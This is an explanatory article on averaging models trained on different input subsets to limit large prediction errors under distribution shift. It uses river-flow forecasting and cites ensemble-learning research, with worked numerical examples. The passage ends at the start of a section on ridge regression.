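# Averaging models trained on different inputs to limit large errors under distribution shift

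## What is an input-subset ensemble, and which errors is it meant to limit?

An input-subset ensemble is a group of models that predict the same thing from different subsets of the available inputs. For a river, one model might use everything on record about the catchment (the land that drains into the river), another only the weather and a few terrain measurements, and another the weather alone. The user then averages their predictions, or counts votes if the answer is a category. Machine-learning researchers have built such ensembles since the 1990s, mostly to raise accuracy on ordinary test data. But a model that does well on familiar data can fail badly on a new kind of data, and averaging models with different inputs is also one way to keep the worst of those failures small.

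River forecasting is one example. People need flow predictions even in the large parts of Asia, Africa, South America and Oceania that have very few gauges, the instruments that record how much water a river carries. In *Prediction in ungauged regions with sparse flow duration curves*, Feng, Lawson and Shen (2020) trained neural networks on gauged rivers across most of the United States and tested them on a large region whose gauges they had left out of training. They used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a sequence one day at a time and carry information forward from earlier days. The inputs, also called features, were daily weather and up to 26 fixed attributes of each catchment, such as slope, soil porosity and mean climate. Each network learned from all the training catchments together. *Multi-Model Ensemble and Reservoir Computing for River Discharge Prediction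 in Ungauged Basins* (2025) trains its LSTM benchmark the same way, citing earlier evidence that this is more accurate than fitting each river separately.

Regional training allows predictions for an ungauged river. The network has no past flows from that river, so it must infer the river's behaviour from the weather and the fixed attributes. Relying on the attributes is also risky, because the training data contain few examples of them. The experiment's dataset covers 671 catchments. Ten years of daily records provide more than two million days of weather and flow but only 671 settings of the attributes, from which the network must learn how slope, forest, soil and rock each alter the runoff.

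### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data on which people use it. Write $x$ for the list of inputs and $y$ for the outcome. The joint distribution of the training data factors into two parts:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

Here $P(x)$ describes how often each set of inputs occurs, and $P(y \mid x)$ describes how likely each outcome is given those inputs. Either can differ between training and use, and $P(x)$ can differ in two distinct ways.

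When an input falls outside the range of the training data, as when a catchment is drier than every catchment in the training set, the model has to extrapolate. How often this happens in a test depends on how the experimenter chooses which gauges to hold out. Feng and colleagues point out that removing single catchments at random usually leaves similar land in the training set, whereas removing a whole region may leave some of its conditions unrepresented.

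Familiar inputs can also occur in new combinations. A training set may contain steep catchments and dry catchments but hardly any that are both. A check on the range of each input will pass such a case without a warning, and *Predicting to new environments* (2012), which concerns models that map where species can live, warns that people tend to overlook these cases when they visualize a model's behaviour. Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, built a detector for them out of the Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far a point lies from the training data that takes correlations between inputs into account:

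$$D^2 = (x - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the training inputs and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. Suppose that elevation and the share of precipitation that falls as snow have a correlation of 0.9 across the training catchments, and put both on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A catchment at +1.5 on both inputs has a distance $D$ of about 1.5. A catchment at +1.5 on elevation and −1.5 on snow is no more extreme on either input alone, yet its distance is about 6.7. This is far from a rare curiosity. When Mesgaran and colleagues examined an Australian shrub that people have introduced to other countries, 10,785 points on the global map lay inside the range of each climate input, and 6,617 of them (61%) had distorted correlations.

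Finally, the relation between inputs and outcome can change, so that $P(y \mid x)$ differs. Feng and colleagues infer this for the American Southwest, an arid region dominated by groundwater, where catchments seem to turn rain into runoff differently than elsewhere in the country. The cause of such a change is often unmeasured, such as the properties of an aquifer. Detecting the change requires observed outcomes from the new region, which are missing if the region is ungauged, and no detector can find it from the inputs alone.

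New input values and new combinations of values lead to extrapolation error, which can be very large because the training data do not determine what a model should predict for them. Dietterich's *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning* explains that, with too little data, a learning algorithm can find many different functions that fit the training set equally well, and any one it chooses may be wrong. A network gives similar answers for similar cases, so it can predict well where the training data are dense even if it has learned a function that misrepresents the physical effect of slope or soil, and the mistake leads to large errors only on inputs unlike those data.

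An input-subset ensemble addresses the part of this risk that comes from particular inputs. If the full network has learned a false effect of slope, or if slope affects runoff differently in the new region, a model without slope among its inputs does not repeat the error unless it picks up slope indirectly through another input. Leaving inputs out does not recover information that nobody measured, a point Feng and colleagues make about hidden processes in ungauged basins.

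### Worst cases, and two meanings of "best member"

Each model in the group is a member. The obvious rival to the group is the full-input model, a single model that takes every available input. To compare them, hydrologists often score each river with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (\text{observed}_t - \text{predicted}_t)^2}{\sum_t (\text{observed}_t - \text{mean observed})^2}$$

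A score of 1 is perfect, a score of 0 is no better than predicting the river's mean flow every day, and scores have no lower limit. The lower tail is the worst end of the distribution of scores across several hundred rivers. The median can be completely unaffected by this tail. If one model scores 0.6 on every river and another scores 0.6 on nine rivers in ten and −5 on the rest, their medians are identical, but the second would be a worse choice for flood warnings. A catastrophic failure is an error beyond a stated threshold, at which a prediction is useless or harmful. The right threshold depends on how people use the prediction.

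A claim that an ensemble "beat its best member" depends on how that member was chosen. Suppose three members predict flow in a new region, and on one day their errors are +6, +1 and −2 millimetres. Their average is off by about +1.7, which is worse than the best member in hindsight, which was off by 1. But nobody could have known beforehand which member that would be. Someone choosing in advance would pick the member with the best record on data from before the shift. If that member was the one off by 6, averaging removed more than two thirds of the error.

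The hindsight comparison measures the value of a perfect choice. The comparison with the member chosen in advance is closer to the decision a forecaster faces, and the two can easily lead to opposite conclusions. In the river experiment, the network with all the attributes would have been a natural choice because it scored very well on randomly held-out catchments, but no selection of inputs was best in every region.

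### How to build one

The procedure is short.

1. Choose $M$ subsets of the inputs, $S_1, \dots, S_M$. They may overlap, and one of them may contain every input.
2. Train one model $f_m$ on each subset. Every model can use all the training examples, but only the columns of data in its own subset.
3. For a new case $x$, feed each model only its own inputs, $x_{S_m}$.
4. Average the results:

$$\bar{f}(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(x_{S_m})$$

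Most of the judgement goes into the choice of subsets.

*The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests* (Ho, 1998) chooses each member's inputs at random. The members are decision trees, which classify a case by a series of tests on its features. For each tree, the method randomly selects a set of features, sets all the others to a constant, and grows the tree on every training example until each end point holds a single class. A new case goes through the same reduction before the tree classifies it. The forest then averages the class probabilities from all the trees, which for fully grown trees is equivalent to a plurality vote. The property that matters under distribution shift is that each tree gives the same answer for any point that differs from a training point only in the unselected features. Ho noted this property and said that it makes each tree generalize in its own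 way.

In her main comparison, each tree used a random half of the features and each forest had 100 trees. On four public datasets with between 9 and 180 features, the forests were more accurate than a single tree using all the features, although the gain was slight on the dataset with nine. On fourteen further datasets, the random subspace method was sometimes better than forests built on resampled training examples, sometimes about the same and sometimes worse. It did best on datasets with many features and many examples, and poorly on those with few of both. Ho concluded that the method needs redundancy, meaning that several inputs carry overlapping information, and suggested adding sums or products of pairs of features where the data have too little. The training and test cases came from the same collections, so these results do not establish that random subsets help when conditions change.

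The idea also applies to models other than trees. Ho introduced it for trees in *Random Decision Forests*, then applied it in *Nearest Neighbors in Random Subspaces* to a classifier that labels a new case by the most similar known cases.

People who know the subject can choose the subsets by hand instead. Dietterich describes a project in which Cherkauer trained networks to find volcanoes in images of Venus, with each subset grouping features from related image-processing operations. According to lecture slides from the University of Auckland, the project used eight subsets drawn from 119 features and four sizes of neural network. The combined classifier matched human experts. A similar attempt on sonar data failed because removing even a few inputs made the individual networks so much worse that voting could not compensate. Feng and colleagues also chose their subsets by hand. Their models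 always received weather data, along with all the catchment attributes, five basic ones (slope, area, forest fraction, soil porosity and maximum soil water content), or none.

In intermediate schemes, a statistical rule chooses the inputs. Tumer and Oza (2001), in *Input Decimated Ensembles*, objected that a random draw can discard all the useful inputs. They trained one network for each class and gave it the features that correlated most strongly with membership of that class. The rule requires at least three classes, since with two it would pick the same features for both. It also relies on correlations in the training data, which is sensible when new cases resemble old ones but riskier under distribution shift, because those correlations may not hold elsewhere.

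Sometimes it is natural to divide the inputs by source, when several sources measure the same quantity. The American river dataset, for example, has three separate weather records for the same catchments. Feng and colleagues used one of them, but a forecaster could train a member on each. These members would differ in the measurement error of their inputs, but they would all use rainfall, so they would not protect against errors from learning the wrong effect of rain.

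### Bagging, seed ensembles and random forests

Several better-known methods also average many models, and they differ from an input-subset ensemble in what they vary.

| Method | Training examples for each member | Inputs for each member |
|---|---|---|
| Input-subset ensemble | All | One fixed subset, in training and in use |
| Bagging | A random draw with replacement | All |
| Seed ensemble | All | All |
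| Random forest | A random draw with replacement | All, with a fresh random shortlist at every split |

Bagging draws a new training set for each member by sampling with replacement until it matches the original in size, so some examples appear several times and about a third do not appear at all. Tumer and Oza count this as a drawback when data are scarce, and note that input subsets avoid it. Another drawback matters more for protection against shift: every bagged member still has every input. If one input predicts strongly in the training data, most members will probably rely on it and make errors together when it is misleading. On a set of DNA sequences, Ho found that pairs of trees in a forest assigned test cases to the same class 75% of the time with random subspaces and 91% with bagging. On satellite images the figures were 82% and 83%, so varying the inputs does not guarantee that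 members will disagree.

The members of a seed ensemble are trained on the same examples with the same inputs, and differ only in the randomness of training, typically in a network's starting weights. Dietterich calls this perhaps the most common way to build an ensemble of neural networks, and cites a comparison on one synthetic and two medical datasets in which it did worse than bagging. It is easy to vary both seeds and inputs in one ensemble. Feng and colleagues trained six networks with different seeds for each of their three input selections, 18 in all. A fair test of the input selections must therefore compare the 18 networks with a seed ensemble, because a comparison with a single network would include any improvement due to the seeds.

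Random forests are the easiest to confuse with Ho's method because both select inputs at random. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) combined bagging with a new random shortlist of inputs at every split, the point where a tree divides the cases in two. Breiman tried shortlists of one input and of roughly $\log_2 d + 1$ inputs, where $d$ is the total number of inputs. Ho's method draws inputs once per tree, although Ho also experimented with redrawing them at each split. With 36 inputs, Breiman's larger shortlist has six. A tree with 20 splits then has a chance of $(30/36)^{20}$, or about 2.6%, of never shortlisting a particular input, and trees often have many more splits. Almost every tree can therefore come to depend on that input. If each tree instead receives one random half of the inputs and keeps it, about half the trees cannot use that input at all.

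## Why does averaging limit large errors, and when does it beat the best member?

A bad prediction from one member still enters the average, even when the members have different inputs. If a false effect of slope makes one of three river models overshoot by 30 millimetres, it adds 10 millimetres to the average. The other two models cancel part of that error if they undershoot on the same day and add to it if they also overshoot. The numerical examples below are illustrations unless a source is named.

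### The ambiguity decomposition

Consider a single case with true outcome $y$. The $M$ members predict $f_1, \dots, f_M$, their average is $\bar{f}$, and member $m$ has the error $e_m = f_m - y$. The error of the average prediction, $\bar{f} - y$, is the average of the errors, $\bar{e}$. For any list of numbers, the mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} e_m^2 = \bar{e}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} (e_m - \bar{e})^2$$

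Subtracting $\bar{e}$ from $e_m$ cancels the true outcome and leaves $f_m - \bar{f}$. Rearranging then gives the ambiguity decomposition:

$$(\bar{f} - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} (f_m - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} (f_m - \bar{f})^2$$

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived this for neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, but it holds for any kind of model. They called the last term the ambiguity. It measures how widely the members spread around their average and is never negative, so the squared error of the average is never larger than the members' mean squared error. The gap between the two is exactly the ambiguity.

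Suppose three members are off by +5, −1 and −2.5 millimetres. Their squared errors are 25, 1 and 6.25, with a mean of 10.75. The average prediction is off by +0.5 millimetres. The members lie 4.5, 1.5 and 3 millimetres from it, so the spread (the mean squared distance) is 10.5. The decomposition gives 10.75 − 10.5 = 0.25, the square of 0.5. The average is closer to the truth than any member here because the one large error has the opposite sign to the other two.

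If three members have errors of +6, +1 and +2, their mean squared error is about 13.7 and their variance is about 4.7. Their average is off by +3, a squared error of 9. The average beats the typical member only on mean squared error, since two of the three members were closer to the truth. Errors with the same sign cannot cancel, so averaging can only reduce the effect of the largest one.

The decomposition does not assume that the members are independent or unbiased, or that the new case resembles the training data, so it also holds in unfamiliar regions. Averaging it over all the days of a river's record and dividing by the variance of the observed flow shows that, on any river, the ensemble's Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency is at least the mean of its members' efficiencies. If three members score 0.6, 0.5 and −5, the ensemble cannot score below −1.3. A forecast with that score would still be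 useless, so the guarantee limits how badly the ensemble can score but does not ensure a good forecast.

The spread does not depend on $y$, so a forecaster can calculate it even for a river with no gauge. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that the spread is a lower bound on the members' mean squared error, since the squared error of the average cannot be negative. If the members disagree widely about a river, at least one of them must be badly wrong there. Close agreement does not show that they are accurate, because they may all have learned the same mistake.

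There is a simpler guarantee about the worst member. An average always lies between the smallest and the largest of the numbers that go into it, so its error can never be larger in size than the largest of the members' errors. Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, give both guarantees together for any convex loss $L$:

$$L(\bar{f}) \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} L(f_m) \le \max_m L(f_m)$$

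Roughly, a loss is convex if each further unit of error adds at least as much loss as the one before. Squared error and absolute error are both convex. The worst member can differ from case to case, so over a whole test an ensemble can easily make a larger maximum error than a member that never failed badly.

### How correlation limits the gain

The decomposition describes a single case after the fact. To predict how much averaging will help over many cases, one needs to know how the members' errors move together. Suppose that each member's errors have mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and that every pair of members has error correlation $\rho$. The squared sum of the errors contains $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances. Dividing by $M^2$ gives

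$$E\big[(\bar{f} - y)^2\big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{M} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)\rho\,\sigma^2$$

If the errors are uncorrelated, the second term vanishes and averaging $M$ members divides the mean squared error by $M$. Perrone and Cooper (1992) derived this case in *When Networks Disagree* and noted that enough members would then make the error arbitrarily small. But with a correlation of 0.5, ten members reduce the mean squared error only to 55% of a single member's, and adding more cannot bring it below 50%.

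Perrone and Cooper expected their assumption to fail as the group grew, and it did. When they trained seed ensembles on handwritten characters, performance on uppercase letters levelled off after only six or eight networks. They concluded that training had found few truly distinct solutions, despite the enormous number of possible weight settings.

The formula needs another term when errors do not average to zero. Bias is the error that a member would make on average if someone repeated its training many times, with new samples of data or new starting weights. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, restate a result by Ueda and Nakano that covers this case:

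$$E\big[(\bar{f} - y)^2\big] = (\text{mean bias})^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,(\text{mean variance}) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)(\text{mean covariance})$$

The biases are averaged before squaring, so opposite biases cancel. For example, members with biases of +2, −1 and −1 have a mean bias of zero. Wood and colleagues show that biases cannot cancel when all the members are of the same kind, as in a seed ensemble, because the members share one bias and the average inherits it in full. Members with different inputs can have different biases, so their biases may cancel in a way that adding more seeds cannot achieve. However, the formula does not determine whether the biases will differ in a new region.

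Maximising disagreement for its own sake would be a mistake, since a member that guesses at random also disagrees with the rest. Wood and colleagues compared ensembles of small and large networks on images of handwritten digits. The small networks disagreed with one another more, but the large ones were so much more accurate individually that their ensemble had the lower error. The same trade-off applies to input-subset ensembles, because removing useful inputs usually makes members less accurate. Using subsets lowers the ensemble's error only if it increases the spread by more than it increases the members' mean squared error.

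Adding a near-duplicate member can also increase the error of the average. Mattei and Garreau consider two members with independent, identically distributed predictions and add a third that is an exact copy of the first. If the members are unbiased with variance $\sigma^2$, the mean squared error rises from $\sigma^2/2$ to $5\sigma^2/9$ because the copied member now counts twice. Adding a model whose inputs differ from an existing member's by only one unimportant feature could have nearly the same effect.

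If the loss is convex, all members are expected to perform equally well, and no pair is more alike than any other, then adding a member never raises the expected loss, but the gain from each new member shrinks quickly. Under the assumptions of the first formula in this subsection, the $M$th member reduces the mean squared error by $(1-\rho)\sigma^2 / (M(M-1))$. The second member therefore reduces it by $(1-\rho)\sigma^2/2$, and the tenth by only $(1-\rho)\sigma^2/90$.

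### When two members beat the better one

Beating the members' mean squared error is easy. Beating the best member is harder, and with two members the exact condition is short enough to derive. Let the better member have root-mean-square error $a$ and the worse one $ra$, with $r \ge 1$. Let $\rho$ now stand for their uncentred correlation, which is the mean product of their errors divided by the product of their root-mean-square errors. Nobody subtracts the mean errors first, so a bias that both members share counts as correlation. The mean squared error of their average is

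$$E\left[\left(\frac{e_1 + e_2}{2}\right)^2\right] = \frac{a^2}{4}\left(1 + r^2 + 2\rho r\right)$$

This is smaller than the better member's $a^2$ exactly when

$$r^2 + 2\rho r < 3$$

Solving for $r$ gives the largest gap in accuracy that averaging can overcome, $r < \sqrt{\rho^2 + 3} - \rho$.

| Uncentred error correlation $\rho$ | Limit on $r$ | Limit on the ratio of mean squared errors |
|---|---|---|
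| 0 | 1.73 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When two members' errors are uncorrelated, their average beats the better member even if the worse one has almost three times the mean squared error. At a correlation of 0.5, the average wins only if the worse member's root-mean-square error is less than about 30% larger. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the average can never beat the better member, and it ties only when the two are equally accurate.

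Perrone and Cooper give a general rule for adding a member to a group of any size $N$, which reduces to the condition above when $N = 1$. The rule becomes stricter as the group grows. If all the errors are uncorrelated and each existing member has a mean squared error of 1, a new member improves the average if its own error is below $2 + 1/N$. That limit is 3 for a group of one but 2.1 for a group of ten, because a larger group already has a low error that a poor new member can raise.

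Bates and Granger's 1969 paper on combining forecasts gives a classic example. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints its table of errors from two methods of forecasting how many miles airline passengers flew in each month of 1953. The two methods had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, while the average of their forecasts had 150, a fifth below the better method. The monthly errors have an uncentred correlation of about 0.56, and $r$ is about 1.02, so the left side of the condition is about 2.2, which is below 3.

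In July the methods were off by −24 and +10, and the average by only −7. In March both were off in the same direction, by 18 and 24, so the average was off by 21. The average was strictly closer than both methods in only two of the twelve months, February and July. It was still more accurate than either method over the year because neither method was reliably better, and a few large cancellations outweighed the many months in which the average fell between the two.

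The error that remains after averaging is mostly error that the members share. From May to December, every error of the combined forecast was negative. Liu and Vasnev found that adding half of the previous month's error to each combined forecast reduced the mean squared error further, from 150 to 103. That correction needs the latest observed outcome, so it can't be used for an unmeasured river.

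### Hedging between two regions

The two-member condition compares the average with the better member, which a forecaster may be unable to identify. Suppose member A has a mean squared error of 1 in a familiar region and 9 in a new one, while member B has the reverse. If their errors have mean zero and are uncorrelated, the equal average has a mean squared error of $(1 + 9)/4 = 2.5$ in both regions.

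| Prediction | Mean squared error, familiar region | Mean squared error, new region |
|---|---|---|
| Member A | 1 | 9 |
| Member B | 9 | 1 |
| Equal average | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Average weighted by the familiar region's record | 0.9 | 7.3 |

In each region, $r$ is 3, well above the limit of 1.73, so the average does worse than whichever member turns out to be best there. But a forecaster with data only from the familiar region would choose A and score 9 in the new region. The average avoids most of that loss, although it scores 2.5 instead of 1 where A is reliable.

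If the forecaster picks the better member with probability $p$, the expected mean squared error is $p + 9(1 - p)$, which is lower than the average's 2.5 only when $p$ exceeds about 0.81. Correlation between the members' errors reduces the benefit of averaging but does not eliminate it. Even with perfectly correlated errors, the average would have a mean squared error of 4 in both regions, and choosing would do better only if the forecaster were right more than about 63% of the time.

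The last row of the table uses unequal weights. Perrone and Cooper derived the weights that minimise the mean squared error. When errors are uncorrelated, these weights are inversely proportional to each member's mean squared error, which gives 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B in the familiar region. With accurate estimates of the error correlations, the weights do at least as well as the best member, and here they give a mean squared error of 0.9. In the new region, the same weights give 7.3 because they were calculated from errors in the familiar region. Equal weights ignore past errors, which is a disadvantage when conditions stay the same but helps when the members' ranking reverses.

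Forecasting research also gives a reason to prefer equal weights, apart from distribution shift. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, concludes that simple averages are hard to beat even though they ignore each forecast's past accuracy and the correlations between errors.

### Smaller errors, but sometimes more failures

An ensemble scores better on squared error when it makes a huge error smaller. But someone who issues flood warnings may care only about whether the error passes a threshold, and averaging can make that happen more often.

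Suppose three members each fail independently with probability 0.1 and are otherwise exactly right. All failures are overshoots, and an error above 5 is catastrophic. If each failure has size 9, one failure moves the average by 3 and two move it by 6. The average therefore has a catastrophic error only when at least two members fail, which happens with probability $3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$. If each failure has size 30, a single failure moves the average by 10, which is enough for a catastrophic error, so the probability rises to $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$.

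The median, the middle prediction of the three, ignores the size of a lone failure. It fails only when at least two members do.

| Prediction | Probability of catastrophe, failures of size 9 | Probability of catastrophe, failures of size 30 |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Mean of three | 0.028 | 0.271 |
| Median of three | 0.028 | 0.028 |

With failures of size 30, the mean has a much lower mean squared error than a single member (36 compared with 90), but it fails almost three times as often. Averaging replaces a rare error of 30 with a more frequent error of 10, which is an improvement only if an error of 10 does less harm than an error of 30. That might be true for a reservoir operator, but it might not be for a yes-or-no evacuation decision.

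Adding members does not necessarily solve the problem. With five members, a single failure of size 30 moves the mean by 6, so the mean fails with probability 0.41. The median of five fails only when at least three members do, which has probability 0.009. In a very large group, the mean would be close to the expected error of $0.1 \times 30 = 3$, which is below the threshold. But if each member failed with probability 0.2, the expected error would be 6, and the mean of a large enough group would almost always fail.

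Mattei and Garreau prove a general version of this pattern. A loss that counts failures is not convex, because it stops increasing once an error has passed the threshold. They show that for such losses, with enough independent members, good ensembles keep improving as they grow and bad ones keep getting worse. Whether an ensemble is good or bad depends on the prediction it approaches as it grows.

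They observed the same split in a medical task. They trained a network to distinguish melanoma from a benign skin lesion in photographs, and made an ensemble by repeatedly switching off random parts of the network. As the ensemble grew, its accuracy rose on images where the limiting prediction was correct and fell on images where it was wrong. Overall accuracy showed no clear trend. Cross-entropy, a convex loss for predicted probabilities, fell on both groups of images.

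The right way to combine predictions depends on the loss. For each loss, Wood and colleagues use the combination closest to the members' predictions, with distance measured by that loss. This gives the ordinary mean for squared error and a normalised geometric mean of the probabilities for cross-entropy. Both cases have an exact decomposition like Krogh and Vedelsby's, so the ensemble's loss never exceeds its members' average loss. The guarantee also holds for an ordinary mean of probabilities under cross-entropy, but the size of the gain then depends on the true class.

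When error is measured as absolute error, the ensemble takes the median of its members' predictions. When it is measured as the share of wrong classifications, the ensemble takes a majority vote. Wood and colleagues show that in both cases the ensemble can do worse than its average member. If three members have errors of 5, 5 and 0, the median is off by 5, while the members are off by 3.3 on average. For voting, suppose three classifiers face a yes-or-no question and each is right on a different third of the cases. Each is wrong two thirds of the time, but the vote is always wrong because two classifiers outvote the one that is right.

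The median lacks the mean's guarantee but protects against a minority of extreme predictions. Two compromises are the trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme predictions before averaging, and the winsorized mean, which replaces them with the nearest remaining value. *Forecast combinations* recommends both when individual forecasts vary widely. With three members, trimming one prediction from each end leaves only the median, so these methods need larger groups to differ from it.

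All the probabilities in this example depend on the members failing independently. If the three members always failed together, for instance because they relied on the same faulty rainfall record, the mean and the median would both fail with probability 0.1, as often as one member alone.

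## Why do models with different inputs make different errors?

Two models can fit the same training data equally well while relying on different inputs. Suppose a forecaster has two rainfall records, $x_1$ and $x_2$, for the same catchments. In the training data the records are almost identical, and on a suitable scale each matches the river's flow. A model with only one record learns to multiply it by about 1. A model with both can use any two weights that add to 1, such as 3 and −2, because $3x_1 - 2x_2$ is almost equal to $x_1$ when the records agree.

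In a new region, the second record reads 6 units too high, while the first record still matches the flow. The model with both records is off by $-2 \times 6 = -12$. The model with only the first record is exactly right, and the model with only the second is off by +6, so their average is off by +3.

Rearranging the prediction shows where the large error comes from:

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 = (w_1 + w_2)\,\frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + \frac{w_1 - w_2}{2}\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

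The training data determine $w_1 + w_2$ accurately. But $w_1 - w_2$ multiplies half the gap between the records, which is close to zero in training, so a badly wrong value has almost no effect on predictions there. If each record has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.999, the gap is typically about 0.045, and with weights of 3 and −2 this term contributes only 0.11. In the new region, where the correlation no longer holds, the gap is −6 and the same term contributes −15.

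Noise can easily produce such weights. Least squares chooses the weights with the smallest squared error in training. Each weight here has a standard error of $\sigma / \sqrt{n(1 - \rho^2)}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\rho$ is now the correlation between the inputs. With 100 examples and $\sigma = 1$, the standard error is about 2.2. If the true weights were 0.5 and 0.5, estimates of 3 and −2 would each be only a little more than one standard error away.

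| Prediction | Second record 6 too high | First record 6 too high | Both 6 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3x_1 - 2x_2$ | −12 | +18 | +6 |
| First record only | 0 | +6 | +6 |
| Second record only | +6 | 0 | +6 |
| Average of the one-record models | +3 | +3 | +6 |

When one record fails, the average is never the most accurate row, but its error is at most half of that record's error. Averaging offers no protection when both records move in the same direction.

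On familiar data, the two one-record models make nearly the same predictions. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, use perfectly correlated inputs as an example of an ensemble with no benefit, since its members make identical predictions. This is correct as long as the correlation holds. A test on familiar data therefore cannot show how much the second model would help after a shift.

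### The cost of leaving inputs out

In the rainfall example, each member could predict the outcome without the other's input. If the outcome depends on both inputs separately, a member that lacks one of them is biased even on familiar data. Suppose that $y = x_1 + x_2$, where the inputs are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. A model with both inputs can predict $y$ exactly, but a model with only $x_1$ predicts $x_1$ and has a mean squared error of 1, half the variance of $y$. The average of the two one-input models is $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, half the correct value, and its mean squared error is 0.5.

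Omitting an input adds much less error when the inputs are correlated. If their correlation is 0.8, the model with only $x_1$ learns to predict $1.8x_1$, because $x_1$ partly predicts the missing input. The average becomes $0.9(x_1 + x_2)$, and its mean squared error is 1% of the outcome's variance, compared with 25% when the inputs are uncorrelated. This is a simple case of the redundancy that Ho thought the random subspace method needs.

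*Learning Curves for Noisy Heterogeneous Feature-Subsampled Ridge Ensembles* (Ruben and Pehlevan, 2023) describes omitted inputs as an implicit form of noise in the outcome. An ensemble member cannot explain the part of the outcome that comes from its missing inputs, so that part disturbs its estimates of the remaining weights, as measurement error would. Averaging reduces this disturbance, but the paper finds that whether the ensemble beats a single model with all the inputs depends on the amounts of noise, data and correlation.

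### Strong inputs that crowd out weak ones

A full-input model can become fragile by learning large opposing weights, or by relying on one strong input and learning almost nothing from many weaker ones. Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum (2006), in *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning*, call the second problem weight undertraining. They cite a neural network that Dean Pomerleau trained to steer a vehicle along a dirt road. The network drove well in one direction but swerved from side to side on the way back, because it had based most of its steering on a ditch that was always on the right in training and had not learned to use the faint edges of the road.

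Sutton and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. Ten weak inputs together determined the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and an eleventh input was a multiple of their sum plus a little noise. They trained logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, on 1,000 examples, and then removed the eleventh input from the test data. Removing it made no difference when it had been only weakly informative, but accuracy fell sharply when it had been strongly informative, even though the ten weak inputs still carried all the information needed.

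Penalising the sum of the squared weights, a common precaution against overfitting, can make a model rely even more on the strong input. If the strong input is five times the sum of ten weak ones, a weight of 0.2 on it gives the same output as a weight of 1 on each weak input. The penalty is 0.04 in the first case and 10 in the second, so training strongly favours the strong input. Putting all inputs on the same scale would reduce this effect.

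The proposed remedy was to train separate models on groups of competing inputs and average them. In the artificial problem, suppose one member uses the ten weak inputs, another uses only the strong one, and both learn the same log-odds $L$ (the logarithm of the odds of a yes). Setting the strong input to zero makes the second member's log-odds 0 and the average $L/2$, which still favours the right answer. But if the strong input reverses, as the ditch did, the second member gives $-L$ and the average is 0. An average of 0 favours neither answer, which is better than a confident mistake but still useless for steering.

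On real text, Sutton and colleagues divided the inputs by hand into two overlapping groups. For labelling names of people, places and organisations in news reports, one group included word fragments and the other included membership of word lists. The combined model scored 86.61 on F1, a measure that balances missed names against false ones, compared with 85.45 for a single model with all the inputs. For marking noun phrases, the scores were 94.77 and 94.34. Both gains are statistically significant, but the test sentences came from the same news sources as the training sentences. The text experiments did not remove any inputs, and the artificial experiment, which removed a strong input, did not use an ensemble. Neither therefore shows directly that the remedy works under shift.

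### Training one model to expect missing inputs

Another response is to keep a single model and train it for the day when some inputs disappear. In *Nightmare at Test Time* (2006), Globerson and Roweis assume that an adversary may set up to $K$ inputs of each example to zero, and choose the weights that minimise the loss after the most harmful deletion. For an example with label $y = \pm 1$, the loss is

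$$\max_{\text{deletions}} \; \max\big(0,\; 1 - y\, w \cdot x_{\text{kept}}\big)$$

After an input is deleted, the loss is zero if the weighted sum of the remaining inputs favours the right label by a margin of at least 1. Suppose four inputs contribute 3.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 to the margin. Deleting the first leaves a margin of 0.6, so the loss is 0.4. If each input contributed 1 instead, the total would be the same, but deleting any one of them would leave a margin of 3 and a loss of zero. Training therefore favours weights that spread the evidence across inputs.

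Globerson and Roweis ran an artificial test with 20 inputs, one of which had a much larger effect than the rest. As deletion of that input became more likely, the error of a standard linear classifier rose, while that of the robust classifier stayed roughly constant. They then trained both kinds of classifier to separate pairs of handwritten digits, using 50 images of each digit, and removed up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random from the test images. The robust classifier again lost less accuracy. On one author's email, it was better at detecting spam until about 20 of the 185 terms were missing, after which neither classifier did better than always guessing the more common class.

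They chose $K$ for each level of deletion using separate examples with the same number of deleted inputs, which a forecaster would rarely have before a shift. The method also protects against inputs that go to zero, rather than inputs that are present but wrong, such as a rainfall record that reads 6 units too high. It would still discourage weights of 3 and −2, since deleting the first record would leave a prediction with the wrong sign.

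### Ridge regression as a rival

In the rainfall example, much of the average's advantage came from the full-input model being badly fitted. An average of linear models is also a linear model. Each of its weights is the mean of the members' weights for that input, counting the weight as zero in members that lack the input. The average of the two one-record models is $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, and a full-input model could have learned those weights.

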